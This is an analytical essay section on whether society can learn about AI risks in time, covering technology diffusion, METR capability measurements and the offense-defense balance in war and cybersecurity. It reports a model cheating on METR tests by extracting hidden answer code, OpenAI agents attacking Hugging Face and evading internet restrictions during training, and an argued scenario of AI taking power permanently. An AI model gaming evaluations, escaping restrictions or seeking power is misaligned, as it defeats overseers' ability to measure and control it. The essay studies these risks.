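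*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) gives the best explanation of why aviation became so safe. Regulators commonly require a critical aircraft system to average a billion hours between failures, and demonstrating that with one test copy would take over 114,000 years. Engineers instead change designs slowly and learn from large fleets of nearly identical aircraft. Reactors are too few and too varied for this. If Downer is right, Wildavsky's trial-and-error method works for jetliners because they make millions of similar flights and the losses from any one crash are limited. Perrow's warning would still apply most strongly to technologies that allow only a few trials, each of which risks enormous losses.

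### Care before any accident

People have occasionally studied a danger before it could hurt anyone. Fear within the Manhattan Project that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere began with Edward Teller in 1942. A bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing energy that would heat more air and cause more fusion. The reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe calculated that the losses would be greater, and the project went ahead with its first test in July 1945. In a report dated 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reached the same conclusion but still recommended further work.

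Calculation suited this question well because it was narrow and physicists understood most of the processes involved. Bomb designers later made a serious mistake about a different reaction. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

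A risk estimate therefore has to include the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose physicists calculate that a test has a 1 in 1 billion chance of destroying the world. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious error, and the real risk in that case is 1%, then the overall risk is about 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

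Once biologists could move genes between organisms, some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. For riskier work, scientists would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The U.S. National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that most of the work was safe.

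Asilomar delayed the research, but the weakened bacteria also made errors less dangerous, so biologists could go back to learning by trial and error. No one found a similar way to test on a small scale whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Asilomar's rules were also easier to enforce because the biologists were a small community, and many of them could lose government grants by breaking them. The agreement did not restrain the Soviet government, which was then building a secret program to develop biological weapons, partly through genetic engineering.

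Both cases show that scientists will sometimes stop to check before anyone has died. They are much weaker evidence that such checks work against a real threat, because the atmosphere could not have ignited and the early DNA experiments appear to have been far less dangerous than some people feared. Thalidomide is a better test, since the drug was harmful and Kelsey kept it off the American market. But while she delayed the application, the company gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called an investigation, and about 10 babies were born with defects as a result. A lapse that small could be fatal with a technology if people could not recover from its first failure.

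## Will AI leave time for the same kind of learning?

Steamboat passengers waited 28 years for a boiler law that worked. Whether people can safely learn that slowly about AI depends on adaptation time, the time a society has between a new capability and the harm it could do at scale. People disagree about how much adaptation time AI will leave, partly because they are measuring different speeds.

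AI companies make their best systems more capable at one speed, and the public and ordinary businesses adopt AI at another. A dangerous ability also takes time to get from the company that first develops it to people who would misuse it. Studies of diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to common use, measure only how quickly people adopt it.

For some harms, that is the right thing to measure. CFCs thinned the ozone layer only because manufacturers put them in huge numbers of refrigerators and spray cans, which took decades. But a terrorist group that wants help with a virus needs just one working copy of the right software, even if no hospital or factory has ever used it.

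### How long earlier technologies took to spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extends this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. Some of their estimates are below.

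| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

These lags end when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it. The 4G figure comes from data on how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Recent inventions don't always spread quickly. Solar power took longer than the telegraph, largely because solar panels were too expensive for decades.

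Across all the technologies, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. If we date today's AI to ChatGPT's release in 2022, that trend predicts a lag of about eight years. A separate trend for inventions since 1990 predicts less than two years, but it is based entirely on three generations of mobile network. The starting date is also debatable, since the ITIF essay traces AI's core ideas to the 1930s and 1940s, and by that dating AI has been slower than electricity.

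In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that long lags occur because invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods) and diffusion each have their own delays. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many on the road until earlier versions had done well on a smaller scale.

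The delays tend to be longest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis shows why people are cautious. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

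Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's large effects will take decades. They expect both benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, so they don't think faster progress in AI methods would change that timeline much. Their view is reasonable for AI in hospitals, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well, because the attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests and didn't depend on customer adoption. Misuse by a small group doesn't need wide adoption either. Their essay also leaves out military AI. They accept that regulators could act too late if adoption were fast enough, so they call the adoption rate a key number to track.

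### How fast people are taking up AI

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% had in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029, about seven years after ChatGPT's release.

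Businesses have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. The actual share by October was only slightly higher.

The newest figure, for the two weeks to November 1, is 25.0%, but the Bureau had changed its question before then. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains that because of an executive order, the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and mentions AI only as the former name. The Bureau had also broadened the question in November 2025, from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any part of the business, so figures from before that change aren't comparable with later ones.

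Other measures of AI use are much higher. The Census figure counts a shop with three employees the same as a company with 30,000, and in Willison's chart, about 40% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025, so some people probably use it at firms that don't report using it.

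The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. That figure seems to come from customers of Ramp, a payment card company, and they may adopt software earlier than most businesses.

ChatGPT spread among individuals much faster than AI did among firms. In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI said 800 million people were using it every week. But many people use AI only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. So far, they seem to be right that availability spreads much faster than serious use.

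### How fast AI's abilities grow

The best-known measure of AI's growing abilities is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this for leading models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Three years later, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is roughly a 270-fold increase, or a doubling about every four and a half months.

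METR warns that these numbers are uncertain. Its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it lacks the staff to test every model. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though most models' new horizons were within the old margins of error.

Cheating also distorts the results. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

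In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

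Progress in everyday work may be slower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks there than METR's trend suggests. He also finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could do reliably grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of that trend predicted.

Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), METR estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because the published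 version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because AI improves faster at some kinds of task than others. It improves fastest where a computer can check the results, because developers can then easily train it on many attempts. Hacking often fits this description, since an attacker either gets into a system or doesn't. METR's trend may therefore be a better guide to AI's progress at cyberattacks than at running a company or growing a virus in a laboratory.

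### What 64-fold growth would mean

Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law, and the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months. There are six doublings in two years, so the length grows 64-fold (2⁶). A system that could do one-hour tasks when the bill was introduced could do tasks of 64 hours, or eight working days, when it became law. In general, if a process takes T months and the doubling time is d months,

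growth = 2^(T/d)

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025) | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 64-fold |
| 89 days (METR's January 2026 estimate since 2024) | About 290-fold |
| 2 months (if progress became twice as fast) | 4,096-fold |

Extending such a trend very far gives absurd results. At four months per doubling, the 28 years that steamboat passengers waited would include 84 doublings, which would turn a one-minute task into one longer than the age of the universe.

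Even if the trend holds for two years, the danger could grow by less or more than 64-fold. Suppose a certain cyberattack takes an expert 40 hours. A system whose horizon grows from one hour to 20 has improved 20-fold by METR's measure, but it would still fail at the attack more than half the time. The next few doublings would raise the danger much more. Danger can therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, possibly by more than 64-fold if the attack becomes easy enough for many more people to try.

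A probability also can't exceed 100%, so if an attack already succeeds 10% of the time, better AI can make success at most ten times as likely. Steps that AI doesn't make easier limit the attacker too. Somebody who wants to release a virus has to grow it first, and if that laboratory work fails 95% of the time, even perfect advice on everything else leaves at most a 5% chance of success.

Fast growth also makes regulators' lessons go out of date. The boilers of 1852 worked in much the same way as those of 1824, so an inspector's experience stayed useful. Airliner designs change slowly too, and Downer thinks this is a large part of why flying became so safe. By contrast, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that its successor followed on November 17, 75 days later. A six-month audit would describe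 a model the company had already replaced.

Outside testers have had to work much faster than that. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. It used five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary.

### How soon dangerous abilities become widely available

A company can block a customer who seems to be planning an attack, but it can't stop that person from using an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the length of tasks that models can do also doubles every four months, the best open models can do tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

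Four months is an estimate for general ability. The delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer if developers of open models leave information about weapons out of the training data, or close to zero if criminals steal a closed model or trick it into helping them. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tricks are very hard to prevent, because a model often has no information about how its work will be used. A persuasive email, for example, might be part of a marketing campaign or an attempt to steal passwords.

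They would rather rely on defenses outside the model, such as email filters and checks on people who order materials for bioweapons. Many of these already exist, which saves time. But software companies, laboratory suppliers and others have to strengthen them, and may have only months to do it.

Nuclear weapons spread far more slowly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, and few other countries have followed, partly because the materials are hard to make. Large AI models also need expensive computers, but people can rent them by the hour.

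Companies can give the rest of society more time by sharing what they find before they release a model. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous ability in a new model in January and releases the model with safeguards in March, and open models catch up in July. Defenders will have six months to prepare if the company warns them in January, but only four if they find out at the release. A legislature that starts work in January and takes two years will finish 18 months after open models catch up.

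### Did the incidents of 2026 lead to learning?

The companies reacted very quickly by older standards. In August, about five weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. By comparison, effective rules for factory boilers took 35 years.

But the companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart. A two-week pause may be long enough to fix a known fault, but it is far too short for a government to write rules. At a four-month doubling time, it delays growth of only about 8%. OpenAI's first pause didn't solve the problem. In September another of its agents got around internet restrictions during training, and the company paused again.

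The best evidence of learning is OpenAI's decision not to release a model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. This resembles Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, except that the seller made the decision and could reverse it. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after news of the decision came out. It may have fixed the problem by then, but the public had to rely largely on OpenAI's word. A company that holds back a model also risks losing customers to rivals. That may be why AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown, as Live Science also reports.

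Governments have done less in direct response. In late September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Illinois's audit law could do more. The steamboat laws suggest that its effect will depend on who pays the auditors and what they can order a company to do.

The European Union gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models in August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but the timing was a coincidence. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. It took more than five years to get from the proposal to the power to fine, which was much faster than the laws on boilers but long enough for the technology to change almost completely.

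Governments have acted much faster when a regulator already had the necessary powers. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading seems to have contributed. Regulators approved new automatic trading halts about five weeks later. They needed no new law because they already had authority over the exchanges. The White House accord gives no agency such authority over an AI company's internal tests, where the Hugging Face attack began.

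## Have new weapons and dual-use technologies favored attack or defense?

More time to prepare for a dangerous AI capability helps only if a defense exists and people can afford it. The same is true of any dual-use technology (one with both peaceful and harmful uses). Tools that help biologists design vaccines may also help somebody design a virus, and their effect on catastrophic risk depends partly on which task they help more. Similarly, scholars of war have long studied the offense-defense balance, or whether new weapons help attackers more than defenders.

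### What the balance measures

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the most influential account of the balance between offense and defense in 1978. He defined offense as having the advantage when a country can destroy its neighbor's army and seize land more easily than it can protect its own. Technology and geography mostly determine whether it does. A wide sea, for example, favors defense because an invader has to cross it. Jervis argued that war becomes more likely when offense has the advantage, because every country then has more to fear from its neighbors.

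Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance more exactly in 1998, as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $1 billion and the attacker would need $3 billion, the ratio is 3 to 1. An invention that lowers it to 2 to 1 helps attackers, even though they would still lose at equal spending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) extends the definition to cyberattacks and other conflicts that aren't about territory.

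Jack Levy, another political scientist, objected in 1984 that scholars used the term in contradictory ways. Some meant how easily an army can conquer territory, while others meant what particular weapons are good for or how much a country gains by striking first. Nuclear missiles favor defense in the sense that they make it hard for one nuclear power to conquer another, but they favor offense in the sense that a country can't protect its cities from them. A claim that AI favors offense therefore means little unless it's clear what the attacker is trying to do.

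### Castles, trenches, tanks and missiles

For centuries a small garrison behind high stone walls could hold off a much larger army. Cannon changed that in the 1400s, and in 1453 Ottoman guns helped break the walls of Constantinople. Engineers responded with lower, thicker walls and angled corners, which were much harder to batter down or storm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) says these fortresses eventually more than made up for the improvement in artillery. One historian it cites thinks defenders had the advantage again as early as 1525.

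In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage. On July 1, 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, more than 19,000 British soldiers died for very little ground. But strong defenses didn't keep the death toll low. Neither side could win quickly, and around 9 million soldiers died in four years.

Fearon thinks people confuse the offense-defense balance with the balance of power when they say that tanks then gave the advantage back to attackers. Their usual evidence is that Germany used tanks to defeat France in six weeks in 1940. But Germany had worked out how to use tanks before its opponents did, so it might have done just as well if France had attacked first. By the 1970s both sides in the Cold War had large numbers of tanks in Europe and knew how to use them, and many analysts thought defenders had the advantage there.

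Nuclear missiles favor defense in Jervis's sense, because no country can conquer a nuclear power without risking its own destruction. The major powers have not fought a full-scale war against each other since the early 1950s, which fits his theory. But as Fearon notes, Europe's major powers also went without a serious war between them before nuclear weapons existed, from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914.

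A weapon can favor defense and still raise catastrophic risk if it makes war less likely but much deadlier, so the offense-defense balance alone can't settle a question about total risk. To use invented figures, suppose that without nuclear weapons, the chance of a war between great powers is 20% per century, and 1% of such wars would kill a tenth of humanity. With nuclear weapons, the chance of war falls to 5%, but half of the wars would be that deadly. The risk of catastrophe then rises from 0.2% to 2.5% per century.

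### Fewer wars when attack was stronger

Jervis's claim that offensive advantage causes war is hard to test, because many inventions help both sides. A railroad can carry an invading army to the border or reinforcements to the defenders. Fearon therefore judged the balance in each period by its wars. He counted a period as favoring defense if its wars were long, with many sieges and few decisive battles, and as favoring offense if they were short and decisive.

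He compared 1648–1789 with 1815–1913, using Levy's data on wars involving great powers. He left out the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, which people at the time saw as a turning point in favor of offense. The table includes only the great powers' battle deaths.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 | 18 |
| Wars between great powers | 20 | 4 |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
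| Average battle deaths in such a war | 152,070 | 38,620 |

By this measure offense was stronger in the second period, so Jervis's theory predicts more wars. But great powers fought each other less than a third as often per year as in the first period. Fearon suggests that leaders fear decisive wars. An eighteenth-century king could fight over a border fortress for years with little danger to his throne, but after Napoleon, one or two lost battles could bring an enemy army into the capital.

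His numerical example assumes that a leader values a share x of the region's territory at √x, so that losing the last piece hurts much more than gaining an extra one helps. Suppose a war will bring either total victory or total defeat, with equal chances. Its expected value is

½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5

which is the same as holding 25% of the territory for certain, since √0.25 is 0.5. Now suppose that a stalemate, with half the territory, is also possible, and that all three outcomes are equally likely. The expected value rises to about 0.57, the same as holding 32% for certain. If both leaders think this way, they would both prefer any split between 25/75 and 75/25 to the first kind of war. For the second kind, only splits between 32/68 and 68/32 will do. The more decisive war leaves more room for a peaceful settlement.

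Some evidence supports this explanation. Fearon finds that between 1648 and the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne because of a war. He also cites a study covering 1815 to 1975 in which 44% of governments that started and lost a war fell violently during it or within three years.

The comparison is still a rough test, as he admits. It covers only two periods, and European diplomacy and ideas about who had the right to rule changed between them. His measure would also count an invention that made battles more decisive as an offensive advantage, even if it didn't favor the attacker. Another of his findings fits Jervis's theory better. Of 67 wars between countries after 1815, 59 were between countries that shared a border or were separated by less than 150 miles of water. This fits the theory because distance favors defense, but neighbors also have more to quarrel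 about.

Even if attackers' advantages make war more likely, they don't always make countries worse off. In the model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, countries fare worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that break out are large. A strong advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker. However, the model concerns countries' average welfare, and a very unlikely catastrophe could matter more than that average.

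### Six centuries of war deaths

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that even technological revolutions have hardly moved the balance. His main evidence is a graph of worldwide war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year, but he sees almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

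Tabarrok finds the same stability in newer fields. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance between attack and defense needs strong evidence.

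These examples are weaker evidence than the war data. One commenter on the essay pointed out that governments keep most of their cyberattacks secret, so outsiders can't easily tell who has the advantage. Gene sequencing only reads DNA, so making it cheaper does little to help someone make and grow a virus.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation for the stability is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a criminal hacker needs to keep other hackers and the police out of his own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore also makes the attacker less secure. He thinks AI's effects will look more like the industrial revolution than like small terrorist groups destroying countries.

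In a later essay he adds that defenders adjust their spending. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but they didn't lead to a wave of assassinations, because the Secret Service bought armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any protection that worked and cost less than the ships. Owners can afford to spend more on protecting more valuable targets.

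This is a good reason to expect fewer disasters than a new weapon seems to threaten, but it weakens the claim in his title. Suppose the navy spends $1 billion to stop the $10,000 worth of drones. No ship sinks, but each dollar of attack now costs $100,000 to stop. By Glaser and Kaufmann's definition, the balance has shifted far toward offense, and the navy's higher spending has hidden the shift.

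The argument also assumes that an affordable defense exists and can be ready in time. A navy that starts designing its defenses after the first drone attack may already have lost a carrier. Presidents are unusually easy to protect, because a single agency is responsible for their safety and has the money to ensure it. An engineered virus could threaten billions of people, and no agency is responsible for protecting all of them.

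### What the death rate leaves out

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, agrees that the offense-defense balance matters for AI but finds the history less reassuring. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, he objects that war deaths don't measure the balance. An offensive advantage may cause more wars and a defensive one may make wars longer, so deaths could rise or stay the same in either case. He is right. In Fearon's table, for example, wars killed more people in the period that favored defense.

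O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas 100,000 years ago the four most powerful groups must have controlled far less than 1%. But governments can rule larger areas partly because they have better roads, records and tax systems. The number of countries has also grown since the Second World War, which we wouldn't expect if technology had steadily made conquest easier. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today.

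For catastrophic risk, though, deaths matter more than the balance between attack and defense. Even if Tabarrok's claim about the balance is wrong, six centuries of better weapons have not clearly raised the rate at which wars kill people. That is evidence about ordinary wars, but much weaker evidence about the worst ones, because the graph includes no full-scale nuclear war.

O'Keefe also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough. Many states have wiped out or permanently conquered others, and it didn't help the victims if their conquerors later had to defend themselves. An AI would likewise need an advantage only once to take power permanently. An advantage that won't last may even encourage an attack, because the attacker has to use it before others catch up.

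History supports this for conquests of particular peoples, such as the indigenous peoples of the Americas. A temporary advantage over all of humanity is much harder to turn into control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. It had few bombs at first, and its people had just fought a long war and had little desire to fight another. An AI might not have those limits, but O'Keefe's argument works only if the temporary advantage is also large.

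O'Keefe next addresses the main point of Tabarrok's explanation. Human attackers usually have to fear their own weapons, but an AI might not. He imagines an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would have to spend huge amounts on sealed shelters, and most would probably die anyway, while the AI would need no protection because machines don't breathe. One reader added that we can learn little from human wars here, because a human victor almost always wants to live in the place afterward.

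That objection refutes the general rule that attackers must also defend. But computers need electricity and spare parts, and people still run the power stations and factories. O'Keefe accepts that his example works only if the AI no longer needs human labor. The danger therefore depends on how far robots can replace the people who keep the computers running, and a graph of human wars provides no evidence about that.

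O'Keefe, however, sees no conflict on the graph before 1600 that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several in each century afterward. The average may be flat while the worst wars become deadlier, and the worst wars matter most for catastrophic risk. Similarly, Fearon found that the great powers have fought each other less and less often since 1495, but that their wars have on average become bloodier. The five he counts in the twentieth century killed an average of 4.3 million soldiers each.

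Another reader suggested instead that wars have become larger, rather than more destructive for those who fight them. England's civil war in the 1600s killed perhaps 4.5% of the country's population but hardly affected the worldwide death rate, because the rest of the world wasn't involved. The world wars involved so many countries at once that they stood out in the worldwide rate, even where the local death rate was lower. O'Keefe accepted this point, but it does little to weaken his conclusion about risk, since only a very large war could kill a tenth of humanity.

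The trend is still uncertain, because it depends on a few extreme wars and records before 1600 are poor. The graph also starts in 1400, so it leaves out the Mongol conquests of the 1200s. By the higher estimates, the conquests killed around a tenth of humanity, compared with about 3% in the Second World War. If those estimates are right, the deadliest wars have not killed a steadily larger share of humanity.

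### Attackers with nothing to defend

Several commenters on Tabarrok's essay raised an objection that doesn't require a hostile AI: someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered virus has no territory to hold and may not care about surviving, so the need to defend doesn't restrain them. One commenter, David Manheim, argued that if Tabarrok's explanation of past stability is correct, we should worry more about biological weapons, because they are an exception to it.

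The best objection to Tabarrok's theory is that states have much to lose, so their restraint is weak evidence of how people with nothing to lose would act. Another commenter noted that rapid-fire guns let one killer shoot far more people in a few minutes. That change would barely show in a graph of worldwide war deaths, even if the balance between states had stayed the same.

So far, lone attackers and small groups have killed few people by the standards of catastrophic risk. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists. It tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed. In 1995 it released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult wanted to kill far more people but lacked the skill. Its failures are reassuring only as long as that skill remains rare, and we would need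 separate evidence to tell whether AI is spreading it.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If willingness and skill are unrelated, then

expected number of attackers = people with the skill × share of them who are willing

Suppose one person in ten million would use a weapon capable of mass killing if they had one. If 1,000 people have that ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.0001, so a long record without an attack would be unsurprising. If a new tool gave the same ability to 100 million people, the expected number would be ten, even though people were no more willing to attack than before. Nobody could have predicted this increase from the earlier record alone.

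The historical sample is also small for the most extreme weapons. The commenter gwern pointed out that physicists have proposed nuclear weapons far more destructive than any that exist, including bombs designed to spread lasting radioactivity. No government has built an arsenal of them, because they would be useless to anyone who still wanted to live on Earth. Fewer than ten governments have ever been in a position to consider building such a bomb, and all of them had countries to protect, so the billions of people who have never built one are not evidence of safety.

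### When both sides get better

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that whether a technology favors attack or defense can depend on how much both sides invest. If each side doubles its forces, the attacker's chances of success may improve or get worse, even though the ratio between the forces stays the same. Most people in this debate instead assume that a technology favors one side or the other.

Their model of a ground invasion illustrates this. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, and at most 10,000 soldiers from each side can fight at any one of them. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it divides its army equally among the ten. The attacker concentrates its army at a few points. It loses two soldiers for every defender at those points, and its remaining soldiers get through.

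| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attacker benefits first because it has more soldiers to send through thinly held points, but the defender benefits later, once it has enough soldiers to hold every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe give France's Maginot Line as an example. The French fortified only part of their eastern border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army came through Belgium instead. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have closed the gap.

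Software works in a similar way. Every large program has flaws, and an attacker wants those that the defender hasn't found, which security researchers call zero-days. Suppose attackers find a share a of all the flaws and defenders independently find a share d. The share that attackers can use is then

a × (1 − d)

If both sides get better at the same pace, this share first rises and then falls.

| Share each side finds | Share attackers can use |
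|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | About 1% |

When attackers and defenders each find only 10% of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly everything they discover. At 90%, attackers find many more flaws, but defenders already know about most of them. Equal progress therefore helps attackers until each side finds 50% of the flaws, and helps defenders after that.

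The model assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. But programmers constantly add new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defense is favored in the long run only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear. They find that reasonable changes to the three assumptions don't remove the basic pattern.

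Their formula also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, but many people never install the repair. If repairs reach only half of computers, the formula for an average computer becomes a × (1 − d/2). The share of flaws attackers can use is then about 10% when each side finds 10% of the flaws, 38% when each finds half, and 50% when each finds 90%. In that case, equal progress always helps attackers. Whether better tools make software safer may therefore depend less on finding flaws than on getting repairs installed.

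An attacker may also need only one flaw. Suppose an important system has 20 flaws, each with the table's probability of being usable. The chance that at least one is usable is about 85% when both sides find 10% of flaws and 99.7% when they find half. The chance remains high well past the turning point. It is still about 85% when both sides find 90%, and falls to about 18% only when both find 99%.

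When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019, software had probably not yet passed the turning point from favoring attackers to favoring defenders. They cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers had rarely found the same flaws as defenders. The best data supported him, though not conclusively. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the initial effect of automated tools was unclear, because attackers would benefit if both sides found more flaws, but defenders would benefit if the two sides found more of the same ones.

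The pattern can also change when attack speeds up more than defense. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay observed that faster attack and faster defense may cancel out, unless some part of the defense can't speed up. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and companies needed 20 days to repair it. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days but the companies' time only to 10, because managers still have to approve each repair, companies that used to finish 10 days before the attackers will now finish 7 days after them.

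The shift toward defense also requires that defenders can eventually cover most possible attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this may be possible against drone swarms but probably not against missiles. Another commenter, who had built a simple simulation of cyberattacks, reasoned that if the number of places to attack is practically endless, raising both sides' budgets helps only the attacker, because defenders will almost never check the same places as the attacker. Engineered viruses may be closer to this case than software is, since it would be hard to make a separate vaccine for each of hundreds of new viruses and harder to give them all to everybody. Defenders would do better with protection that doesn't depend on predicting which virus will be used, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air.

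## What follows from AI serving attack and defense in many fields at once?

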